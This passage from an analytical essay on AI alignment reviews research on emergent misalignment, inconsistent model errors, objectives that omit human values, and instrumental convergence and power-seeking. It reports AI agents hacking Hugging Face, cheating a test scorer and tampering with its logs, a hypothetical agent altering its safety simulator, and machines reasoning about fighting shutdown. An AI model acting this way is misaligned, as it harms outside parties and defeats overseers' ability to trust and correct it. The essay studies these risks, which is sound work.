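Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and found that bad code wasn't essential. They trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects. Every kind of bad advice had the same broad effect. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice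 had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice, such as never to see a doctor.

The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning, giving a model higher scores for wrong answers. A score carries much less information than thousands of written examples, so the researchers suggest that the training may have drawn on something the model had already learned.

To find out what that was, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, each active only on some texts. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training, and then the ten that had the strongest effect on misalignment. One of these, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, stood out. Turning it up in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and turning it down in the badly trained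 models led to fewer such answers. Some reasoning models that had learned to give wrong answers mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their private reasoning.

This fits the idea that training changes the character a model plays. Changing a feature and seeing the behaviour change is much better evidence than finding that the two occur together. But the feature's label is an interpretation, which the researchers chose by looking at the texts and words most closely linked to the feature, with help from another AI model. A feature that is active when villains speak may have other roles that nobody has noticed, and one that matched no human idea would have been hard to name. The model's remarks about a "bad boy" may be an effect of its training rather than the reason for its answers.

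### A character or a resemblance

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that it is a mistake to talk of an evil character. They used the model's internal activity before the harmful training to measure how similar 822 test prompts were to the training data. The more similar a prompt was, the more evil the model's answer tended to be after training. The correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evilness of the answer averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that answers always became less evil as distance increased. The researchers averaged scores over groups of prompts and reported the network layer with the strongest result, so the link is probably weaker for single prompts.

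The researchers then compared this with a model simply told to play an evil character, and its answers showed no such pattern. If harmful training turned the other model into a complete villain, its answers should be about equally evil even when a prompt had little to do with the training.

The format of the training data also mattered. When the researchers kept the content but changed the format, for example by turning bad medical advice into computer code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. They found no single "evil" pattern that all the models shared. One pattern marked misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, but removing it from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned.

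These are good reasons to doubt that the model undergoes a complete change of character. They are weaker objections to the view of Marks and colleagues, who think training shifts the odds between characters and refines one of them. A crooked mechanic may lie about cars and money but give honest advice about poetry. A language model also learns from human text which prompts are similar, so the prompts closest to the training data may often be those where such a person would behave badly.

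Another experiment suggests that a model's response to harmful text depends on whether it treats the text as its own words or someone else's. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes putting eight examples of harmful advice into a model's prompt, with no further training. When the examples were financial advice presented as demonstrations of how to answer, 32.4% of the model's scored answers to other questions were misaligned. For sports advice, the figure was 33.8%. When the same advice was presented as documents, the figures were 0.7% and 1.0%. An author would make a similar distinction, because reading a swindler's letter doesn't make a character a swindler. A simpler explanation is that only the demonstrations give the model a pattern to continue.

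Some of the reported misalignment may have little to do with malice. *Position* (2026) trained a model on harmless statements of taste, some about art and others scatological, and classed 5.88% and 4.52% of its coherent answers as misaligned. An earlier study reported 4.01% for a model trained on insecure code. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, but a rate of a few percent is weak evidence that a model has become evil.

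Evidence about reversing misalignment also needs careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment with about 200 examples of good behaviour, as one might expect if training only had to restore the old character. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to realign its models almost at once, but most of this effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

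Models differ widely as well. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight models and thirteen training datasets, and finds no clear link between a model's size and how easily it becomes misaligned. Deception increased most consistently, and all the models became less coherent. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect as broad but uneven, and finds that a model's activity before the narrow training partly predicts which questions will later get misaligned answers.

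The experiments show that a language model can generalise in ways the CoinRun agent couldn't. GPT-4o connected bad car advice with bank robbery without being taught to, and many people would see the same connection. It is less clear whether the model acquired a *goal*, because most of these tests score answers to questions. A model can suggest a robbery in one reply without having the persistence to carry one out when something gets in its way.

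### Consistent failures and scattered ones

A system that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time, as the CoinRun agent did. Many real failures look more like muddle. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, measured how much of the error in language models is of each kind. They generally gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

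$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Suppose the right answer to a question is 0. One model always outputs 2, and another outputs 2 half the time and −2 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4, but the first model's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

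Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. When a model reasoned longer or took more actions, variance accounted for a larger share of its error. Among repeated attempts at a single question, those with longer reasoning were also much less consistent than shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate.

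On easy questions, the larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than the smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were no more consistent and sometimes less so, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which means they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

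Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs may cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, much of the argument about what an AI's goals consist of would matter less, because its worst failures wouldn't serve any goal.

The conclusion goes further than the evidence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the main result may come from the questions. On many of them, a short argument can make only one or two answers look right, but a long argument can do so for several. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers whatever the model was like.

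The measure also gives only the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as a model gets better at everything. In a discussion under *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, someone imagined a model with almost no error, nearly all of it from variance, and asked why that should be reassuring. One of the researchers answered that when such a model did pursue something it wasn't trained to pursue, it would be less likely to pursue the same thing every time, which is a fair point about accidental goals. Another agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name.

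A mistake in an exam is also weak evidence of a wrong goal. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times is probably misinformed, not pursuing that answer as a goal. A model with a secret long-term aim would have little reason to reveal it in a chemistry exam. The researchers are right that such a model would register as biased if it kept causing the same bad outcome, but these tests gave it hardly any opportunity to do so.

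Hägele and colleagues believe that what their tasks rewarded was close to what people wanted. They worry that when the two differ, bias will come to dominate as models improve, because better models will be better at whatever their training rewarded.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

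In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) describes how the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats and tried to tamper with its logs.

This goal was a familiar one, since people invented scores and students also wonder what examiners are looking for. The incident fits Carlsmith's view that when AIs misbehave, they mostly do so for reasons people can understand. It also resembles CoinRun, because a score, like the right-hand end of a level, is only a sign of what the makers cared about. A goal can therefore be in human terms on the concepts reading and still be unrelated to anyone's welfare.

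The agents' behaviour was also fairly coherent, since hundreds of them worked on the same problem for days. But they shared a message board, so one agent's idea could spread to all the others. The models in Hägele and colleagues' study answered each question separately and could not influence one another in this way.

At least one agent could recognise the attack as wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a forum discussion of the report, includes a passage in which the agent concludes that another agent has probably uploaded harmful data to Hugging Face, calls this "malicious" and takes no part. The passage doesn't show whether the agents that joined in had the same thought.

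The investigators' evidence about the agents' motives came largely from records of what the agents did and wrote, but the reason an agent wrote down may not be what caused its behaviour. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of the report, also says that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

Even accurate records would leave several explanations open. The agents may have wanted a high score for its own sake. They may have thought their instructions were to pass the test and believed they were following them. Or they may have been playing the part of a hacker in a contest where outwitting the organisers is part of the game.

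Researchers could try to separate these explanations by rerunning the test in a sealed copy of the same systems. They could tell some agents that any answer obtained by cheating would count as a failure, and tell others that nobody would record a score. Agents that had misunderstood their instructions should stop cheating after the first message, and agents that wanted the score itself should lose interest after the second. Agents playing the role of a hacker might continue after either one.

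## Whether pursuing a goal means giving no weight to what it leaves out

A score on a hacking test doesn't go down when a company outside the test is harmed, so if the OpenAI agents were after a high score, that goal gave them no reason to spare Hugging Face. Some people think that every goal gives no weight to what it leaves out, and that a system good at pursuing the goal will use those things up.

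### The argument from omission

Suppose an AI system's objective includes only some of the things people value, and the system ranks plans only by that objective. If a plan scores slightly higher by sacrificing something the objective omits, the system prefers it, because the loss doesn't affect the ranking. A more powerful system will find more plans like this.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective is based on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes reduce outages but increase the risk of a catastrophic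 blackout. An agent that acted at random would be much safer, because it would struggle to get even one change accepted.

The company could forbid changes to the thresholds once it knew about the problem. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually fix a failure they have identified, but think there are far too many possible failures to list in advance.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI's objectives to contracts. People leave gaps in contracts because a complete one would be impossible or too expensive to write, and they sometimes rely on a court to fill the gaps later, when more is known. AI developers should expect gaps in objectives too. But a builder who finds a gap in a contract usually has a reputation to protect and some decency, while an AI has only what its designers and training gave it.

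It seems safe to assume, then, that objectives will leave things out. It is less obvious that a system always gains by sacrificing them.

### Ad revenue and well-being

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn the argument into a theorem. They imagine a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute. But the attributes compete for limited resources, so once the resources are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

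Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue ($A$), the quality of users' engagement ($B$), the diversity of the content ($C$) and the well-being of the community ($D$). They value the sum of the four scores, while users' limited attention imposes a constraint:

$$U=A+B+C+D,\qquad A^2+B^2+C^2+D^2\leq 100$$

Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers leave it out, along with diversity. The system maximises the other two.

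Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each (these scores are invented), and that no score can go below 0. As the system raises revenue and engagement by lowering diversity and well-being, the total climbs from 16 to a peak of 20, when all four scores are 5. Revenue and engagement then add up to only 10, and the system can raise that to 14.1 by reducing diversity and well-being to 0. The total is then also 14.1, which is lower than at the start. The designers would have seen the site improve for a while, and might have taken this as evidence that they had chosen a good objective.

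Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If any well-being were left, the system could still trade a little of it for a little more revenue, so the process wouldn't have settled.

This doesn't always make the person worse off. If all four scores had started at 3, the total would have risen from 12 to 14.1, even though diversity and well-being had gone. The robot can leave the person arbitrarily badly off only if at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough and changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition would fail if, for example, each unit of well-being given up always yielded exactly one unit of revenue and the designers valued the two equally, because they would lose nothing however far the trade went. Usually, though, extra revenue is worth less the more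 of it there is, or requires giving up more and more well-being.

The assumption about resources is the most open to challenge. In this model, lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for the others, but in reality attributes often help each other. Miserable users may leave the site, and the factory in the earlier example ran quietly because doing so helped its output, although its objective didn't mention the neighbours.

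Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways the same robot could be useful. The first is for it to hold every omitted attribute exactly where it was, so that any gain in its objective would be a real gain. This is difficult because nobody has a list of everything the robot must leave alone. The second is to keep updating the objective. At the start of the website example, revenue and engagement are the scores most worth raising, so the designers can safely ask for those. When all four scores reach 5, they should stop the system.

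Updating the robot's objective works only if the robot doesn't waste what it takes, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them make the update. If it might destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off at once. But a robot that met these requirements and also left omitted attributes alone could eventually reach the best possible state, even with an incomplete objective at every step.

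### Getting the objective right in advance

Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer would have to specify if nobody could update the objective later. They study objectives that rank outcomes regardless of how the system brings them about, and they assume the system is capable enough to find the plan with the highest score.

In the simplest version of their model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let $q$ be the chance that an outcome picked at random is safe, $a$ the chance that the system will be able to bring about any given outcome, and $v$ the chance of safety that the designer requires. The objective must then contain at least this many bits of information about what the designer values:

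$$\frac{1}{a}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{q}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right]$$

The expression in brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer and harder to pick out. The factor $1/a$ appears because the designer can't know in advance which outcomes the system will be able to reach, so she has to identify enough safe ones that it can probably reach at least one.

Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is reachable, and the designer requires a 50% chance of safety. The bracketed term is then about 4 bits and the total about 4 million bits, roughly the text of a novel, which is no obstacle for modern training. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be much larger, because specifying a single outcome for their coding agent might take terabytes and the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

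The theorem treats outcomes as unrelated, so a system that learns it is bad to poison everyone learns nothing about whether it is bad to freeze everyone. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to outcomes that come in clusters, where one example reveals the value of every outcome in its cluster but of none outside it. They argue that the designer's task would still be enormous. To reach this conclusion, they assume that the outcomes in a cluster are either all reachable or all unreachable.

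This is plausible for narrow clusters. But a cluster as broad as "people are alive, healthy and free" contains so many outcomes that a powerful system could nearly always reach one of them, so $1/a$ would be close to 1. Trained systems can generalise broadly, though not always well. For example, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery after being trained on bad car advice.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a system with a poor objective can be useful if it doesn't pursue the objective too hard. They penalise it for straying from a default way of behaving. With a strong enough penalty, even an objective that contains very little information can give better results than the default. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning. However, a restrained system may also miss the best plans.

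### Dividing one unit of resources

In these models, whatever the objective omits has a weight of zero. Whether a small positive weight would be safer depends on the shape of the objective.

Suppose a system divides one unit of resources between its project, which gets $p$, and people, who get $h$, to maximise $p+0.01h$. Moving resources from people to the project always gains a hundred times as much as it loses, so people get nothing, just as they would if their weight were zero instead of 0.01. They would get nothing at any weight below 1 and everything at any weight above 1.

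If the system maximises $\ln p+0.01\ln h$ instead, the logarithm makes each further loss matter more as people's share shrinks. The system stops when moving a little more in either direction would gain nothing:

$$\frac{1}{p}=\frac{0.01}{h}$$

Since $p+h=1$, people get about 1%. Other shapes give other results with the same weight:

| What the system maximises | People's share |
|---|---|
| $p+0.01h$ | 0 |
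| $\sqrt{p}+0.01\sqrt{h}$ | 0.01% |
| $\ln p+0.01\ln h$ | about 1% |
| $\min(p,0.5)+0.01h$ | 50% |

In the last row, the project can use only half of the resources, so the system gives people the rest.

All four systems pursue their projects and could be equally good at getting around obstacles. So we can't work out what will happen to people just by knowing that a system has a goal, or even by knowing how much weight it gives them.

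Whether 1% is enough for people depends on what is being divided. One percent of a galaxy's resources is far more than people have ever used, but if people get only 1% of the world's food, nearly everyone will starve. A system that started on Earth would be dividing up the Earth's resources long before it had a galaxy's to share.

### Caring a little

People who hope a superintelligence would have partial concern for humans usually assume it would have the resources of a galaxy. Keeping people comfortable would take almost none of those resources, they argue, so it would only have to care about people slightly.

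In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares discusses horses, which people no longer need for most work but still keep in large numbers because some people like them. He accepts that an AI that enjoyed having people around wouldn't kill them, provided it preferred them to anything it could make from their atoms. But he thinks nobody knows how to build such an AI.

In *If Anyone Builds It*, an imaginary bird makes the hopeful argument that a rich alien civilisation could surely spare a tiny fraction of its wealth to put the correct number of stones in its nests. Another bird answers that this wouldn't be even a low priority for the aliens. Applied to the division example, her answer means that the weight is zero, in which case the logarithm makes no difference.

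An AI might still give some weight to what its goal leaves out. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supposes that an AI picks up millions or billions of preferences from its surroundings, including one for "free people getting what they want", and spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on that one. Yudkowsky and Soares still expect a bad result. They argue that giving an AI some human values is different from giving it all of them with a low weight.

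The AI might grant every wish anyone makes, including a wish for humanity to be destroyed. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, because they are the most numerous animals. Its preferences could also affect one another. Many people who love nature would remove parasites that cause agony if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might similarly want to change them first.

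The logarithm doesn't protect against this, because it guarantees a share only for whatever the objective counts as people's welfare. If the objective measures how many people are alive but not how free they are, the argument from omission applies again within the 1%. The system will give up people's freedom if that lets it keep more of them alive.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI that behaves well 95% of the time must be 95% good. But a list of ways to misread a phrase doesn't show that an AI is likely to misread it. In this example, the AI already cares about something it learned from people's use of the phrase, and the open question is how closely its preference matches what they meant.

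Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers wouldn't have to list every human value and could instead try to make an AI care about whatever people are trying to achieve. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes this as possible in principle, but unrealistic with current methods and while developers are racing one another. People who like horses keep them fed and healthy, but also breed, geld and ride them. This suggests that an AI could also care about people in some ways without giving full weight to what they want.

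### Is human value fragile?

This pessimism draws on an older claim that human value is *fragile*, meaning that if a powerful enough optimiser pursues values even slightly different from ours, we will find the result almost worthless. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and says that losing any one would lose most of the expected value of the future. For example, an AI with every human value except the love of novelty might find the best possible day and repeat it forever.

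Whether he is right depends on how the things people value combine. Suppose people value three things and there are three units of resources to divide among them. An AI ignores one and splits the resources equally between the other two. If the value of the future is the product of the three amounts, an equal three-way split is worth $1\times1\times1=1$, but the AI's split is worth $1.5\times1.5\times0=0$. If the value is the sum of their square roots, the three-way split is worth 3 and the AI's is worth about 2.45, which is 18% less.

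Leaving out consciousness would seem to make everything else worthless, since nobody would be there to enjoy it, while leaving out music would seem to lose only the value of music. Yudkowsky doesn't treat every difference as fatal either. He adds that we might even want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just those three qualities.

Carlsmith accepts that an AI with unchecked power over the future could be disastrous if its values were slightly wrong. But he points out that the usual arguments for this would also apply to small differences in values between two people, or between one person's values at different ages. If those arguments are right, we should also worry about giving most humans that much power. Readers who find that conclusion absurd have some reason to doubt the arguments, though an AI would probably differ from us much more than we differ from each other.

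Yudkowsky now relies less on near misses. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says the book doesn't emphasize the old thesis much because current technology is too poor to get that close. He expects parts of an AI's objective to be roughly right in training but to be maximized by something very different from what its makers hoped for. This is the smiley-face problem, and it would remain even if human value were fairly robust, because the AI would miss by a wide margin.

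### Goals with limits

Fragility matters most if an AI optimises its values without limit. Companies will want AIs that pursue results over several years, but Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build one that optimises every galaxy for the rest of time. An AI that wants paperclips in the long run and staples within five minutes may just make staples. Developers could also train an AI to refuse harmful options, whatever its goal.

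A short-term goal limits what a system will attempt, but it doesn't make the system avoid harm that the goal leaves out. If the goal covers only the next five minutes, the system gives no weight to anything that happens afterward, and it will accept a plan that causes damage then.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even a system with a goal it can fully achieve could keep using more resources to make success slightly more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the world's resources would give a project a 99% chance of success and all of them would give it 99.9%. If success is worth 1 to the system, taking the other half gains it 0.009. It will take everything if it values leaving that half to people at 0.005, but not if it values leaving it at 0.01. Limiting the goal therefore means that a much smaller concern for people can be enough to protect their share, but some concern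 is still necessary.

### When indifference follows

A system is indifferent to human welfare if its objective leaves welfare out and nothing else makes the system take it into account. Uncertainty about what people want could do that, as in the off-switch game, and so could a rule protecting people, whether designed in or learned in training. A system can have either and still pursue a goal. The system that maximises $\ln p+0.01\ln h$ spends 99% of its resources on its project and still isn't indifferent to people. This system is hypothetical, but it shows that not all possible goal-directed systems are indifferent to human welfare.

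Indifference does the most harm when the system can keep gaining by using what people need, it searches hard enough to find ways of doing so, and nobody can correct it in time. In those circumstances, a system that gives people a small weight may treat them just as an indifferent one would, as the system that maximises $p+0.01h$ does.

The engineer in the opening section planned to build a system with a large positive weight on human welfare. She would also have to decide how to combine welfare with the task in the system's objective, and find a measure of welfare that still matched what she intended when the system maximized it.

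## Whether an indifferent system has reason to act against people

A system indifferent to people might still leave them alone. Most of us are indifferent to the pebbles on a beach, and we leave nearly all of them where they are. A machine that computed digits of pi in an empty desert, using its own solar panels, could give human welfare no weight and never trouble anyone. The argument from omission explains why nothing in such a system's objective would hold it back if it could gain at our expense, but it doesn't establish how often the system could gain that way.

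### Goals that help with almost anything

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still be harmful, because advanced systems of any design will show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". They will try to improve themselves, protect themselves from damage, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Almost all of them will also try to stop anyone from changing their objective or corrupting the part that measures how well they are doing.

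Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He presents the thesis partly as a way to make predictions. We can predict that a system will pursue a goal its designers have reliably given it, and a system copied from a human brain may have inherited that person's motives. When we have neither kind of information, we can still ask what would help with nearly any goal. He expects this method to predict the behavior of more intelligent agents better, since they are more likely to notice what would help them.

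Survival is the simplest example. The pi-computing machine has a reason to keep running even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't compute more digits once someone switches it off. A machine looking for a cure for malaria has the same reason.

Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the same goal may matter even more than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little when someone destroys one copy. By this reasoning, the pi machine could accept shutdown if a faster machine took over the calculation, but it would have a reason to stop its operators from giving it a different task.

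None of this requires hatred, or any feeling at all. But a system can have a reason to resist people and a better reason not to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pi machine can compute 1,000 trillion digits this year, and there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off halfway through. If it does nothing, it can expect

$$0.8\times1000+0.2\times500=900$$

trillion digits. If it fights for control of the switch and wins, it gets all 1,000. If it loses, they dismantle it at once and it gets none. Fighting is worthwhile only if its chance of winning is above 90%. If the operators were certain to switch it off immediately, though, it would have nothing to lose, and even a 1% chance would be worth taking. The machine is equally indifferent to people in both cases.

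### Three outcomes

"A wide range of final goals" is vague, but a small example can make it exact. A system has to choose between two paths. One leads to a single outcome, A. The other keeps two outcomes open, B and C, and the system can choose between them later. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw the values it gives to A, B and C independently from the same continuous distribution, which means that ties have probability zero. Each outcome then has a one-in-three chance of being the best, and two of them are on the second path:

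$$P(\text{best outcome is on the second path})=\tfrac13+\tfrac13=\tfrac23$$

Suppose one path leads to shutdown and the other keeps $k$ outcomes open. If each outcome is equally likely to be the best by the system's own standard, the probability that the best one is on the second path is $k/(k+1)$, or 99% for 99 outcomes. A system that pursues its best outcome therefore usually has reason to avoid shutdown, even if it doesn't value survival or having options.

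The probability depends on the assumptions about the values. If B and C were always worth the same to the system, the probability would fall to a half, because keeping both open would be no better than keeping one. If the system's makers had successfully trained it to accept shutdown, A would be worth more to it than a random draw would suggest.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a much more general result that doesn't require the values to be independent. The proof works by taking any set of values and counting the ways of rearranging them. For example, the values 10, 3 and 1 can be assigned to A, B and C in six ways, and four of these put the 10 on the second path. With any three different values, the largest lands on the second path in four of the six arrangements.

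For their main theorem, they consider an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited time. What matters to such an agent is the situation, or the repeating pattern of situations, in which it ends up. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of these long-run outcomes. If $D$ contains a relabelled copy of everything in $D'$, and the two sets don't overlap with the agent's remaining outcomes, then for every reward function $R$

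$$\#\{\text{rearrangements of } R \text{ favouring } D\}\;\geq\;\#\{\text{rearrangements favouring } D'\}$$

In Pac-Man, a ghost may be one step to the player's left. If the player moves left, the game ends and stays on the "game over" screen, while other directions leave thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. For any reward function, most rearrangements of its rewards across outcomes therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble Pac-Man's scoring system.

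Turner and colleagues mention Marvin Minsky's idea that a machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, might turn the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment. Some researchers think such worries are anthropomorphic because they come from imagining that machines share our hunger for power. In the theorem, however, the tendency to seek power comes from the layout of the environment, and the agent could be anything that chooses optimally.

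### What the theorem leaves open

The proof covers a world with a finite number of situations, in which the agent knows which situation it is in and always acts optimally. Real agents see only part of their world and make mistakes. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold for such agents, but they haven't proved it. The result also depends on how much the agent values later rewards. In their small example, an agent that cares only about its next reward is equally likely to go either way, regardless of how many options each leads to.

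Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, measured by how well an optimal agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that agents don't always tend to seek power in this sense, using an example in which the move that leads to more power has only a 1/3 probability of being the best one. This can happen if, for example, a slow road leads to all three possible outcomes and a fast road leads to only two of them. The slow road gives more power, but an agent in even a slight hurry will take it only if it wants the third outcome most.

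The tendency to keep options open can make a machine resist shutdown, but it can also be harmless or even helpful. Turner and colleagues point out that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options.

The step from keeping options open to acting against people is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues suggest that patient, optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents. They acknowledge that nobody yet understands formally whether, when or why seeking power leads an agent to disempower others, and that designers usually try to specify good reward functions rather than choosing them at random.

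### How much the tendency predicts

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how much of the idea holds under weaker assumptions. He drops the reward functions and considers an agent facing a series of choices and chance events that lead to a final outcome. Each plan gives every outcome a probability. In this framework, an agent gains power when it can bring about a wider range of these probabilities.

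He assumes that the agent maximises its expected value and that its goal is random in a limited sense. No outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of values is impossible, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. If one position offers all the options of another and some new ones, the agent is then more likely to choose it. If the new options let the agent improve on every plan it had without them, whatever its goal, it will almost certainly choose the more powerful position and accept at least a small risk to reach it.

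Survival roughly fits this description, because a surviving agent could usually get much the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing, and it can also do other things. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned. Money, energy and computing power fit insofar as they help with everything. But real choices nearly always close off some options as they open others. For example, earning money takes time, and even gathering information can arouse suspicion.

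When each choice has its own advantages, an agent's preference depends on what kind of goal it has. Tarsney proves this with an example, illustrated here with four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

| What the agent wants | Value of ruling one out | Value of boosting one |
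|---|---|---|
| To avoid one bad outcome; the others are all fine | 1 | 5/6 |
| To get one good outcome; the others are all worthless | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first position, and one that is hard to please prefers the second. We can't say which position an agent will see as more useful unless we know which kind it is. Tarsney shows that any complete ranking of positions by power will sometimes lead to the wrong prediction about what a random agent is likely to choose.

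The problem mostly disappears if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. That position serves almost any goal better than the alternatives do. Tarsney expects most agents of the kind he describes to find it tempting, unless they can already expect a very good result without it or would lose a great deal by seeking it. If future AIs live in a world like ours, where many others hold power and trying to take it is dangerous, he thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what they will do. The pi machine faced the same choice on a smaller scale, since it had reason to fight its operators only when it was very likely to win or had little to lose.

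Gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could choose any topping without objection. Each has absolute power over the pizza. But when people want different things and won't defer, one person has the power to get a result only if the others lack the power to prevent it. The same applies when operators want to switch off a machine that needs to keep running.

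### From some power to all of it

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the argument for catastrophic risk needs much more than this. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he separates three claims. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger one is that many intelligent agents would probably pursue power. The strongest, which he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

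Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI might likewise find power useful but decide against seizing it because of other things it values. Some misalignment wouldn't change this. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but that would give it little reason to overthrow anyone. To have a strong reason, it would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or want something else enough to outweigh all its other values.

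This is a good objection to the idea that every capable agent will seize control. It has less force against an agent that is indifferent to people, because that agent lacks the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank. The chance of getting caught or an easier way to get the money might still deter it. His objection is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that developers will build indifferent systems, and only partly a reason to think such systems would be safe.

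To show that systems need not be so single-minded, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and mentioned saving lives and preventing suffering. This is evidence that the model understood the limits people would want, but it is weaker evidence of what an agent would do in the middle of a task, when nobody has asked it about ethics.

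One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorem is that it concerns shutdown, whereas the risk argument needs a reason for an AI to seek control over humanity. Resistance to shutdown would mainly explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already seeking it. This objection is right about the argument for total disempowerment, but a system that fights its operators for a hospital's power supply can do serious harm without wanting control over anyone else.

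Another objection is that the danger, as the theorem describes it, looks too easy to fix. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that an agent can move between but never leave, each involving something harmless like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most rearrangements of any reward function will favour entering it, so we could make AIs safe by telling them about it. Replying that a clever agent would see all these states as more or less the same means giving up on counting states as a way to predict behaviour.

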